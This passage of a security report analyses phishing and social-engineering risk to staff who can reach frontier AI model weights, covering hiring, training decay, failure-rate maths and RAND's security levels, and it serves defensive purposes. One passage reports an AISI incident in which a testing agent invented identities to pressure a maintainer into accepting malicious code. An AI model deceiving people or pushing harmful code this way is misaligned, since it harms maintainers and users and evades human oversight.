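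|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 0 | 0.15 | 4% | 14% | 4.6 years | 10% |
| Doubles every year | 0.69 | 0.15 | 19% | 57% | 10 months | 41% |
| Anthropic's growth, nobody leaves | 0.99 | 0 | 22% | 63% | 8 months | 46% |
| Anthropic's growth, moderate departures | 0.99 | 0.15 | 25% | 68% | 7 months | 50% |
| Anthropic's growth, high departures | 0.99 | 0.30 | 28% | 72% | 6–7 months | 53% |

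The leaving rate matters little at this pace of growth. Even if nobody left, more than three in five employees would have been there for less than a year.

Real companies don't hire as smoothly as this model assumes. Even without the model, at least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 must have joined after 2024, because only about 940 people worked there at the end of that year. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023. At least 94% of the September 2026 workforce therefore joined after 2023, so almost the whole company is new by Bullée's four-year standard.

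The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that median tenure at Anthropic is roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based the estimate on the company's age and growth, so its similarity to the table is expected, and it is not separate evidence of how many people leave.

OpenAI expanded at a similar rate, growing from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to Pasricha, so at least half of its staff had been there for less than a year. That was three years ago, and OpenAI's position in the table today would depend on its current growth and leaving rates.

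Anthropic's new employees may be less naive than the youngest staff at Twente. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment. An experienced engineer has probably seen plenty of phishing at earlier jobs, but still has to learn what a normal request looks like at Anthropic.

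That may be harder at a company where much of the activity is automated. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A new employee there has to learn which automated messages are routine as well as which colleagues are real, and has little time to study either.

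### What growth does to training

Hiring can weaken the effect of a briefing across a workforce even if nobody forgets it. Suppose a company briefs all its staff on one day each year and doesn't brief new employees until the next session. If it grew as fast as Anthropic and had an annual turnover rate of 15%, 43% of its workforce would have missed the last briefing after six months, and 68% after a year. At a company of constant size with the same turnover rate, the figures would be 7% and 14%.

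Trained employees also forget. Those at the German surveying office lost their initial gain at a rate that would leave about a third of it after six months. At Anthropic's growth rate, only 57% of the staff at that point would have attended the briefing, so the average gain across the workforce would be about 19% of the original. In this estimate, forgetting reduces the gain more than turnover does, but turnover still removes almost half of what remains.

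The holding company's induction course did not work well enough to fill the gap. Monthly simulations have the practical advantage of reaching each new employee within weeks. But embedded training teaches only the people who fail a simulation, and at Anthropic's growth rate the typical employee would have received about seven monthly simulations since joining.

Hiring also distorts the failure rate that an employer uses to judge its programme. Under the table's assumptions, a company growing at Anthropic's pace would have a failure rate 50% higher than its established staff alone. For a company of constant size, the difference would be about 7%. If the fast-growing company stopped expanding, its failure rate would fall by about 28% over the following months without any change in training. A sudden burst of hiring could also hide a real improvement. Employers can avoid both mistakes by reporting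 results separately for people in their first few months.

### New access matters more than a new job

The people who can reach model weights may turn over at a quite different rate from the company as a whole. Anthropic's headcount includes sales, legal and administrative staff, and a developer might add hundreds of them without giving anyone new access to weights. A developer may also choose longer-serving people for its most sensitive work. But competitors are keen to hire the engineers who train and run large models, and early employees may have less financial reason to stay once they can sell their shares.

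To apply the formula to this group, a developer would have to measure g and a for the group itself. Here a includes everyone who gives up access, even if they stay at the company, and τ is measured from the day a person's access begins.

That date matters because people change roles. An employee who moves to a team that handles weights after five years at the company counts as experienced in tenure data, but now has new software, new colleagues and new kinds of approval request, and is suddenly worth a tailored attack. Someone could transfer to Google DeepMind from another part of Google after a decade of service and still be as vulnerable to an attacker as a new hire.

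A developer could withhold access to the weights from new employees for, say, their first three months. If the extra risk is limited to those months, the delay would prevent it from reaching the weights. It would also give them time to receive a few simulations and learn how colleagues normally ask for things. But in a team growing as fast as Anthropic, a quarter of the members would be waiting at any time, and a manager with a deadline would be tempted to make exceptions.

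The effect of the induction training would also fade during the delay. An employee who forgets at the same rate as the surveying office's staff would retain about 58% of the initial gain after three months. The leaflet at Twente seemed to stop working within two weeks. Training should therefore come just before access begins and cover the requests that people with this access receive.

New employees are a security risk even while their access to the weights is delayed. An attacker who takes over a newcomer's account can write to the rest of the company as a real colleague and look up who works with the weights.

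Contractors are easy to overlook because employee headcounts normally leave them out. Some may never receive the developer's phishing simulations, especially if they use another company's email system. They may also work for several clients with different rules, which makes it harder for them to recognize an unusual request. A developer that gives contractors access to weights therefore has as much reason to train them as it does its employees, and to repeat the training if they return for another project.

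### People on their way out

Employees who are thinking of leaving have had the most time to learn the company's habits, but they are exposed to fake recruiters, as the sham interviews at Binance showed. If 15% of a company of 5,300 people leave in a year and each spends three months looking for a new job, about 200 of them are looking at any moment, not counting people who look and decide to stay.

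Two of the lures in the holding company's simulations were about jobs. A "Job Invitation from Google" fooled 4.6% of recipients, slightly below the average for all lures, but it went to only four of the company's 30 groups, probably fewer than 200 people. A message saying that the recipient had been added to a careers site fooled 7.3%. Both went to work addresses, where a job offer looks odd. A real recruiter is more likely to write to someone's personal account, and a patient impostor can hold several conversations before sending anything harmful.

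In the AI industry, a generous job offer doesn't show that a recruiter is fake. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's staff costs above $100,000 per person per month. An engineer could reasonably believe an extravagant offer from an unknown start-up.

Someone with such an offer may not want their manager to know. Developers could make it easier to ask for help by naming a contact in the security team who will check a recruiter without telling the manager. They could also tell all staff, before anyone starts looking for another job, never to open a recruiter's files or run a coding test on a device that can reach company systems.

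Former employees no longer receive simulations or warnings, but they still know who handles the weights and how those people usually ask each other for things. An attacker posing as a recruiter, a journalist or a former colleague could get that information from them in an ordinary conversation. Closing their accounts on the last day doesn't prevent this, so exit interviews should include a warning that someone may approach them this way later.

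## Do these findings carry over to technical staff facing tailored attacks?

No public study appears to have measured how long people with access to model weights retain anti-phishing training or how often they fail simulations. Any estimate for this group rests on studies of other people, most of whom faced cruder attacks than a determined thief would attempt.

Tailored attacks could raise the failure rate without making training less useful. If a tailored message fooled twice as many people as a generic one, among both trained and untrained staff, training would still prevent the same proportion of failures. Researchers have measured how much tailoring raises failure rates several times, but they have hardly studied whether it also weakens the effect of training.

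### Engineers, scientists and security leaders

The few published comparisons don't show that engineers click on phishing emails less than other employees, even though they know more than most about web addresses, logins and malicious software. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) describes a test in which the security company F-Secure sent one of four phishing emails to each of 82,402 people in four organisations. Two of the organisations had separate departments for IT and for DevOps, whose engineers run the systems that build and release software. In one, 26% of DevOps staff and 24% of IT staff clicked, compared with 25% of the whole organisation. In the other, 30% of DevOps staff and 21% of IT staff clicked, compared with 11% of the whole organisation.

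The technical departments were no better at reporting the emails. In the first organisation, IT came third and DevOps sixth out of nine departments. In the second, DevOps came twelfth and IT fifteenth out of sixteen.

F-Secure sells security services. Connor doesn't give the size of the departments, so the large gap in the second organisation may come from a small number of people. Some engineers may also click on a suspicious link deliberately, to see what it does. If that explained most of their clicks, few would then enter a password. But NCC Group, another security company, found that people at IT services companies who clicked in its tests entered their login details 62% of the time, compared with 53% across all sectors. That figure covers everyone at those companies, including sales staff, so it is only weak evidence about engineers.

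Expertise in IT or security doesn't make people immune to phishing. In a survey by the security company Arctic Wolf, nearly two-thirds of IT and security leaders admitted clicking on phishing links, according to ITPro's *77% of security leaders say they'd fire staff who fall for phishing*. One in five had failed to report such a mistake. The survey doesn't show that these leaders are more susceptible than anyone else, because a career in IT offers many chances to click.

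The evidence on scientists is mixed. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.3% of scientific staff at a German university clicked in a 2024 simulation, compared with 7.0% of other staff in a separate one. The simulations used different lures, which could easily explain such a small gap. At Twente, almost half of the unbriefed academics installed a program because a stranger on the phone asked them to.

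Knowing about phishing isn't clearly protective either. Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018), in *Phishing in an Academic Community*, found that students at an American university who had received cybersecurity training were less likely to fall for phishing, but those who said they understood what phishing was were more likely to fall for it than those who knew nothing about it. Neither pattern shows cause and effect, because people who had clicked were overrepresented among survey respondents and training wasn't assigned at random. Lain and colleagues also found, in their 15-month trial, that employees who often used computers for very specialised work were more susceptible than others.

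There appear to be no public failure rates for security-cleared staff, and none of these studies compares senior executives with the rest of the workforce. A clearance is probably a poor guide to who will be fooled, because vetting checks for reasons someone might betray an employer, such as debts or divided loyalties, and a person can pass it without being good at spotting an impostor.

### A closely supervised group of 70

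The nearest published equivalent to a team with access to weights is a unit of about 70 people at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government research institution. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) analysed four and a half years of phishing simulations there, ending in 2016. The same security officer served the unit throughout, wrote training specifically for it and warned staff about current scams. Staff knew their unit was taking part. Only 8.7% of them left each year, so most had plenty of practice.

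Staff click rates in the first 12 exercises ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, with a median of 11.9%. In a group of 70, one person's click changes the rate by about 1.4 percentage points, but chance alone can't explain so wide a range. The officer sent the same parcel notice three times, and its click rate fell from 28.6% to 12.2% and then to 7.7%, or from roughly 20 people to five. Staff may have learned to spot parcel scams, or they may just have recognised that email. In August 2016, after about four years of exercises, 15 of 73 people (20.5%) opened the attachment in a fake email about an unpaid invoice.

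Greene and colleagues surveyed staff after that exercise and two others the same year. They concluded that people clicked when an email fitted what they were doing at work. Those who opened the invoice often handled payments or contracts. One had spoken the previous day to a new colleague in accounts payable and assumed the email came from that person. Several who did not open the attachment had looked up the sender in the staff directory and found nobody by that name.

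People who clicked also tended to worry about the consequences of doing nothing, such as missing a payment or ignoring a supervisor, while those who didn't click worried about malicious software. Conscientiousness can therefore make an employee easier to fool. An engineer responsible for keeping a model's training running has good reason to respond quickly when a colleague seems to be locked out.

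Staff gave these explanations afterwards, and no more than half of the people who hadn't clicked answered any of the surveys. The exercises also had no control group, so they can't show how much the training helped. But a fifth of this small group opened a dangerous-looking attachment despite individual attention from a committed security officer.

### Tailored emails

Czybik and colleagues ran the largest test of tailored phishing, at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. A week before it began, all 7,741 employees received a briefing email with links to training material. The researchers then sent each person one simulated phishing email. Some were generic, and others used information about the recipient that the researchers or their software had found online. The table gives clicks as a share of the emails delivered.

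| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues say that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate, but this compares different kinds of people. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, since nobody could write them a tailored one. To check for this, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information. Their average click rate was about 5.9%, so AI tailoring raised the rate by roughly three-quarters among comparable people.

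The researcher's own emails worked about four times as well as generic ones. With 99 recipients, their true success rate could plausibly be between 17% and 34%, and a different writer might have done better or worse. The researcher spent only seven minutes on each person, five reading and two writing, while a state that wanted model weights could spend months.

The automated emails cost about three cents each and came from small models that anyone can run on their own computer. Czybik and colleagues consider their results a conservative estimate of what an attacker could achieve, and newer models may well come closer to the researcher's success rate.

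Employees with the most information about them online were the hardest for the AI to fool. They clicked on 6.3% of its tailored emails, hardly more than the 5.3% to 5.6% for generic ones, while everyone else clicked on more than 12% of the tailored emails. One possible reason is that the software made slightly less use of the available facts when there were more of them. Another is that prominent academics may be more used to unsolicited invitations. This is mildly reassuring for well-known AI researchers who face automated attacks, but it may not hold for an attacker who reads their papers and talks to them carefully.

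A message can also be tailored to a workplace without using personal facts. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test at a large university in which AI-written emails posed as internal mail. Emails on a common phishing topic drew a click from 1 of 216 recipients, and emails on a timely topic drew clicks from 40 of 227. Emails that seemed to come from a supervisor drew 46 clicks from 241 people. These differences are much larger than any effect of training in the controlled trials.

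Small experiments in 2024 produced higher click rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a click rate of 12% for a control group that received generic emails and 54% for emails tailored either by AI or by human experts. The study had only 101 participants in four groups, so these figures are much less precise than those from Braunschweig.

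Tailoring may also reduce reporting. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working American adults AI-written phishing emails and asked what they would do with each. When an email named only their employer, they chose to open the link 31.9% of the time. This rose to 43.0% when the AI could also use their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. Reporting fell from about 25% of responses to about 16%, because more people would have clicked or deleted the message. The first recipient in a team would then be less likely to warn the others.

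The participants knew that every email was fake, so the differences between emails are more informative than the percentages. Their confidence in spotting phishing did not clearly predict their answers. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly reports that readers found AI-written emails based on public social media data less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails.

Personal details could also make an email less convincing. One participant in Francia and colleagues' study became suspicious because an email mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of their job. Others noticed that the message should have come through a different channel, such as a phone call or a work chat. An attacker who studies someone for weeks will make fewer of these mistakes, and one who has taken over a colleague's account may make none.

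### Phone calls and long conversations

Most simulations use a single email, whereas a serious attacker can phone the target or chat with them for weeks before asking for anything. TA419, for instance, sent its malicious link only to people who had replied. Researchers know much less about how often such attacks succeed.

The small experiment at Twente is still the best evidence on phone calls. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a different experiment, in which an AI system called 240 people recruited online. Even in the group given the strongest warning beforehand, 33% disclosed sensitive information. Participants had agreed to take part in an experiment and may not have treated the information as their own to protect, so the figure is weak evidence of how an engineer would treat a real caller. It does suggest that a warning shortly before a call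 offers only partial protection.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested how people respond to a request from someone they have come to trust. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI system. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner, a difference of about six people. The study concerned romance scams, and its participants had no employer's rules to follow, but it is one of the few controlled tests in which the deceiver had several days to build a relationship.

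AI systems are also very persuasive in shorter conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. AI changed people's views on British policy more than elite competitive debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence.

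Much of this advantage would disappear if the AI had to pass for a colleague. It typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. It would still be a formidable impostor, and an attacker could run many such conversations at once.

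Months later, AI's effect on people's views had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This would not matter to an attacker, who needs the target to act only once. A more important difference is that the participants broke no rules by giving to a well-known charity, whereas an employee who knows that nobody may grant access over chat has a reason to refuse.

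In July 2026, a technical target refused to approve malicious code from an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given AI agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

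One failed attempt isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The maintainer was also reviewing code, which means looking for problems, so the situation was more like a screenshot test than a normal inbox. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. It stresses that the test conditions were unusual and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the episode shows that software can now attempt the kind of patient approach from several angles that once required a team of people.

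The same agent also sent messages meant to get people or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Training employees does not stop the coding tools that act on their behalf from following an attacker's instructions.

### Would training work better or worse for this group?

Forgetting and inattention affect experts as well as beginners. Radiologists and baggage screeners miss rare targets despite years of practice, so a briefing for engineers will probably wear off too, though perhaps in a different way. Someone who builds login systems reads web addresses every day and is unlikely to forget how, but nearly all the messages they receive are genuine. A reminder to be suspicious is probably more useful to them than another lesson.

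A small team would plausibly do better than a hospital, because its members know that what they protect is valuable, their employer can afford to coach each of them, and real attacks on AI companies make the warnings believable. But this is almost untested. The unit at NIST had a dedicated officer and tailored training, and its results still depended heavily on the lure. Gordon, Wright and colleagues studied an intensive course for healthcare staff who kept failing simulations, and it did not bring them up to their colleagues' level. However, people selected for repeated failure are a poor guide to how a whole team would respond.

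Results could be worse against tailored attacks because people learn to recognise familiar signs of phishing, and a good attacker avoids them. Students in the letter-search experiment who practised with planted Ts became no better at finding Os. At Braunschweig, generic emails succeeded slightly less often than those in the 2024 simulations, while tailored ones succeeded much more often. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff have become better at spotting generic emails. But they point out that holidays and inactive accounts could have lowered the success rate, and tailored emails would succeed more often even if nobody had learned anything.

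In the most direct comparison, a trial by Rozema and Davis, training seemed to help more with emails that were hard to recognise than with easier ones, although that result was fragile. There is therefore no good evidence that tailoring makes training less effective, though it is reasonable to suspect that it does when the training consists of lists of warning signs.

A habit that doesn't depend on those signs might transfer better. Hydari and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger and others with 355 students and staff at a university. Some learned rules for spotting phishing, while others had mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about the request in a message. Ten days later, 13.4% of the rules group and 7.5% of the mindfulness group fell for a simulated attack. The gap probably amounts to fewer than ten people, and the test did not use a patient,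 well-informed attacker. Still, people can pause to ask why someone wants something whether the request comes by email, by phone or from a fake recruiter.

Even if training worked equally well against tailored messages, it would lower click rates much less than tailoring raises them. At Braunschweig, seven minutes of research raised the click rate on the researcher's emails from about 6% to 24%. Embedded training at UC San Diego Health reduced the odds of failing by 9.5%, and the same reduction at Braunschweig would have lowered the click rate from 24% to about 22%. A 19% reduction, like the one among hospital staff who completed the interactive exercise, would have lowered it to about 21%.

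## How much does a lower failure rate protect a group of fifty, and can it be measured?

An attacker usually needs only one person to fall for a message, so a developer should care more about the chance that anyone fails than about the share of staff who do. Training can lower that share a lot while hardly changing the chance that anyone fails.

Suppose that an attacker targets n people, and that each has the same probability p of falling for the attempt, whatever the others do. Each person resists with probability 1 − p, and all of them resist with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

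P(at least one person fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to three illustrative failure rates: 10%, 8.3% (1.7 points lower, the average difference training made at UC San Diego Health) and 5% (half the original rate). It treats a second attempt on the same person like an attempt on someone new.

| People targeted | p = 10% | p = 8.3% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty, once each | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.3% |
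| Ten, once each | 65% | 58% | 40% |
| Five, once each | 41% | 35% | 23% |
| Five, four times each | 88% | 82% | 64% |
| Five, ten times each | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.3% |

With fifty targets, an attacker is still very likely to succeed even if the failure rate is halved. Cutting the group from fifty to five lowers that chance far more, to 41%, without any training. To match that by training all fifty, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate from 10% to about 1%. The 1.7-point gain lowers the attacker's chance about as much as removing nine people from the group.

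RAND recommends reducing the number of people authorised to access weights. For this calculation, though, n has to include everyone whose account or approval could open a route to the weights, such as an administrator who can reset an engineer's login. A short list also gives less protection against a persistent attacker, because trying five people ten times each gives the attacker the same chance as trying fifty people once.

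Training slows such an attacker down. For a better than even chance of success, the attacker needs seven attempts at a failure rate of 10%, eight at 8.3% and fourteen at 5%.

Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* made this kind of calculation well known by warning that a campaign of ten emails had a greater than 90% chance of claiming a victim. It also reported that 23% of recipients opened phishing messages and 11% clicked on attachments. For ten emails, the formula gives 93% using the opening rate and 69% using the click rate, so the warning seems to have counted people who only opened an email.

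Recent failure rates in ordinary simulations are much lower. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives median click rates of 1.4% for email and 2% for phone-based tests, although Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) had only 35 phone-based campaigns. At 1.4%, an attacker who tried fifty people once would have a 51% chance of fooling someone, and halving the rate would cut that to 30%. Training therefore makes the most difference when few failures are likely to begin with. Good tailored attacks succeed more often. At the 24% rate that one researcher achieved in Braunschweig, an attacker who targeted only five people would have a 75% chance of fooling someone.

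### Where the formula goes wrong

Colleagues who receive the same lure tend to pass or fail together, because some lures fool almost nobody. If an attacker picked one of the ten UC San Diego Health lures at random and sent it to fifty similar people, the chance of at least one click would be about 92%. Putting the lures' average failure rate into the formula gives 99.9%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two weakest lures. This protects the group very little, because trying a second lure would bring the chance back above 99%.

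People also differ, and lasting differences explain much of the repeat clicking that Hydari and colleagues studied. If ten of the fifty fail 30% of the time and the other forty fail 5% of the time, the average is still 10%, and an attack on all fifty is about as likely to succeed as before. But an attacker who can pick out five of the susceptible ten has an 83% chance of fooling at least one, compared with 41% for five people chosen at random. The developer's own simulation records would be very useful for choosing them, so those records need careful protection too.

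The formula overstates the risk to a typical individual who faces repeated attempts. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, employees clicked on 5.67% of the simulated emails. If everyone had been equally likely to click, 37% would have done so at least once in eight emails. In fact, 32% did, because some people, including those whose emails carried no warning banner, clicked more often than others.

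#### When someone raises the alarm

The formula also ignores reporting. Suppose an attacker approaches people one at a time, and each person either falls for the message (probability p), reports it (probability r) or ignores it. If the first report ends the attack, then over a long series of approaches:

P(someone fails before anyone reports) = p / (p + r)

With a failure rate (p) of 10% and a report rate (r) of 20%, the attacker succeeds a third of the time. Halving the failure rate or doubling the report rate lowers this to 20%. A report rate of 20% is plausible, since office staff who used computers every day reported 22% of the simulated emails in the trial by Lain and colleagues.

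Real reports are less decisive, because an attacker can change the story, write to a personal account or contact everyone at once. In the simulations that Verizon analysed in 2015, the median time to the first click was 82 seconds, but Lain and colleagues found that only about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes. Staff may also miss the attacks that matter most. A manager at MITRE, an American research organisation, told Verizon that employees there detected 10% of the advanced attacks that reached their inboxes.

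Cutting the group also leaves fewer people to report an attack. Lain and colleagues estimated that a phishing campaign against 100 people would produce between 8 and 25 reports. At the same rate, fifty people would produce 4 to 12, and five people about one at most. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results applied to very small organisations or to companies of specialised IT workers, and a team with access to weights could be both small and specialised.

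#### When a failure doesn't reach the weights

A developer can limit what a single compromise exposes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report about protecting research secrets, makes this compartmentalisation its central principle. If q is the chance that a failure exposes the weights, pq replaces p in the formula.

Suppose that q is 10%, and that each compromised account gives the attacker an independent chance. With fifty targets, the overall risk is 39% at a failure rate of 10% and 22% at a failure rate of 5%. Training now makes a substantial difference because other defences make any one compromised account unlikely to lead to success.

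But the chances may not be independent. If the same control guards every account, an attacker who can get past it once can get past it every time. If there is a 10% chance that the control is faulty, halving the failure rate through training reduces the overall risk from about 10% to about 9%. The value of training therefore depends on whether the defences behind each person fail separately or together.

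### What a test of fifty people can show

In a group of fifty, an improvement of 1.7 percentage points is less than one person. No single round of testing could detect it.

Before their trial, Ho and colleagues calculated how many people they would need for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five points, if there was one. (Statisticians call this chance the power of a study.) The answer was 2,095 per group. That figure allows for failure rates of up to 50%, where results vary most, so a developer with a lower rate would need fewer. A standard approximation for the number per group is:

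10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without training and p₂ the rate with it. The 10.5 comes from requiring 90% power at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 580 people per group, and detecting a fall to 8.3% takes about 6,000. A team of fifty can supply only two groups of 25, so training would have to cut the failure rate from about 40% to 5% for the trial to detect it reliably.

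A perfect score also proves little. If fifty people take one test and nobody fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is the value of p for which (1 − p)^50 = 0.05. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a simple way to approximate this limit for complications they had not yet seen, by dividing three by the number of patients. For fifty people, that gives 6%.

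If the true failure rate were 5.8%, a second attack of the same kind on the same fifty people would have a 95% chance of fooling at least one of them. If one of the fifty had failed the test, the upper limit on the true rate would be 9.1%. For a team of five with no failures, the upper limit is 45%.

Treating the upper limit as the likely failure rate would be a mistake, though. For events that are possible but have not yet happened in the data, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the result with outside evidence, because cautious upper limits can mislead when people use them in further calculations.

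Suppose a developer expects a failure rate of around 10%, based on studies elsewhere, and gives that estimate as much weight as results from 20 people. After fifty people pass, its best estimate falls to 2 in 70, or 2.9%. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty, the chance that the next attack of the same kind fools at least one of them is about 67%. That is lower than 95%, but still much higher than a perfect score seems to suggest. A different kind of attack could be even more likely to succeed.

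### Better ways to test a small team

Medical researchers face the same problem with rare diseases and with astronauts. The Institute of Medicine's *Small Clinical Trials* (2001), which NASA requested, recommends designs that get more information from each participant, such as comparing people with themselves over time. It also recommends using outside data, so a study of bone loss in space could include results from earlier flights and from immobile patients with osteoporosis. It warns that confidence intervals from small trials will often be too wide to be informative, and advises caution about generalising.

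A developer could test its fifty people every month for a year, which would produce 600 results. These are worth less than results from 600 different people, because someone who fails once is more likely to fail again. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of results by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tests per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. The 11-point gap in repeat clicking that Hydari and colleagues found suggests a ρ of roughly 0.11. The 600 results would then give about as much information as 270 independent ones.

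Monthly tests could also measure how long a briefing's effect lasts. The developer could brief people in random order through the year, then compare those briefed recently with those briefed months earlier. It should also randomise the lures. If it set stopping limits in advance, it could end the study as soon as the answer was clear. According to the National Academies, such sequential designs need fewer participants on average than an equally powerful study of fixed size.

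A full year of results from one team falls well short of the roughly 1,160 needed to detect a halving of the failure rate. Four or five developers with teams of fifty could reach that number together. Detecting a gain of 1.7 points would take more than forty such teams, and there aren't that many frontier developers. To pool their results, the companies would also have to use comparable lures and the same definition of failure. They may be reluctant to show competitors how easily staff with the most sensitive access fall for a message, so an outside body might have to collect the results and publish only the totals.

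Reporting is easier to measure than failure. Detecting a rise in the report rate from 20% to 40% takes about 105 people per group, compared with 580 for a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%. In the simple model above, the two improvements are equally valuable. People differ more in how often they report than in how often they click, so a year of monthly tests on fifty people would be worth only about 115 independent results, but two developers together could supply enough results to detect the rise in reporting. They should also record how long the first report takes, because a report that arrives after the attacker has used a stolen login may be too late.

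None of these designs deals well with an attacker who spends weeks on one person. RAND recommends red-team exercises, in which an outside team imitates the attackers a developer is worried about. A developer would learn little from the success rate of three or four exercises, but it could examine each one to find out what made the target trust the impostor, whom the target asked for advice, when the security team heard about the attack and what the compromised account could reach. A successful exercise proves that a route exists and shows where to block it, while a failed one shows only that this team did not find a route in the time it had.

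## What protects the weights when someone is fooled, and what is left for training?

A developer can set up its systems so that an attacker can't get the weights by deceiving just one employee. Each of the usual defences blocks some deceptions but not others, and people operate nearly all of them. Employees therefore still need training, but it doesn't have to teach them to spot every lie.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) asked specialists how likely various attacks would be to succeed against an average technology company. They gave an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 a 40–60% chance of using social engineering to get closer to the weights. The chance rose to 60–80% for a lone professional with several weeks, and above 80% for criminal syndicates and states. The hypothetical company already gave new employees basic security training and required a second login factor,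 usually a text message or an app, so the estimates take ordinary precautions into account. They are rough summaries of opinion, not measurements.

### Training and access at RAND's five levels

RAND describes five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Training against deception | Access to the weights |
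|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic course for new employees | Relevant groups of staff, using a password and a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular compulsory training for everyone; simulated phishing | Weights stay on servers; staff log in with hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | How to avoid phishing, notice an approach and report it | Caps on the number of people; approval by several people; limits on copying |
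| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | No new training; instructions for reporting improper access by outsiders | Copying limits built into hardware; a delay on code changes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new training | Isolated network or special hardware; nobody works on the system alone |

RAND recommends no additional training for the levels above SL3, where developers face the attackers they should fear most. At those levels, it relies on isolation, hardware and independent layers of defence. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

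RAND sets no target failure rate for these training measures and doesn't require evidence that the training works. The closest it comes is suggesting, at SL3, that the security team stage attacks to check whether employees report them. It describes the simulated phishing at SL2 as a way to find and educate employees "who are not compliant with the security policies". But someone who falls for a convincing lure has not necessarily broken a policy, and the controlled trials give little reason to expect the education to help much.

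RAND also borrows from US government rules. SL3 includes the security requirements for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes controls equivalent to the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the programme that requires Google's phishing tests. A developer that followed RAND's advice up to SL4 would presumably run the same tests.

### What each defence stops

A hardware security key defeats fake login pages like TA419's because it signs each login together with the address of the site that requested it, so a signature made for an imitation site does not work on the real one. Codes sent by text message or generated by an app are much weaker. RAND mentions a criminal service that gets past them and rents for $400 a month, and an attacker who talked their way past an authentication app at Uber in 2022.

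The key does not help once malware is running on the employee's computer, as it was at Binance, because the malware can wait for a genuine login and then act. RAND therefore recommends using the key again for each sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about a minute after the last login. This shortens the attacker's opportunity but does not remove it, since an engineer working with the weights will be using the key anyway.

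Removing access from people who don't need it protects against every kind of deception aimed at them, and it lowers an attacker's chances more than realistic training could. RAND suggests that at SL3, no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights under a copying limit, no more than 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the specialists thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

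A short list of people with access can also be misleading. In its 2026 report on protecting research secrets, RAND warns that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal material that its user is not allowed to open. An attacker with an ordinary employee's account could ask the assistant for that material. This is a practical concern because the Binance thieves used an internal AI tool.

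#### A second person's approval

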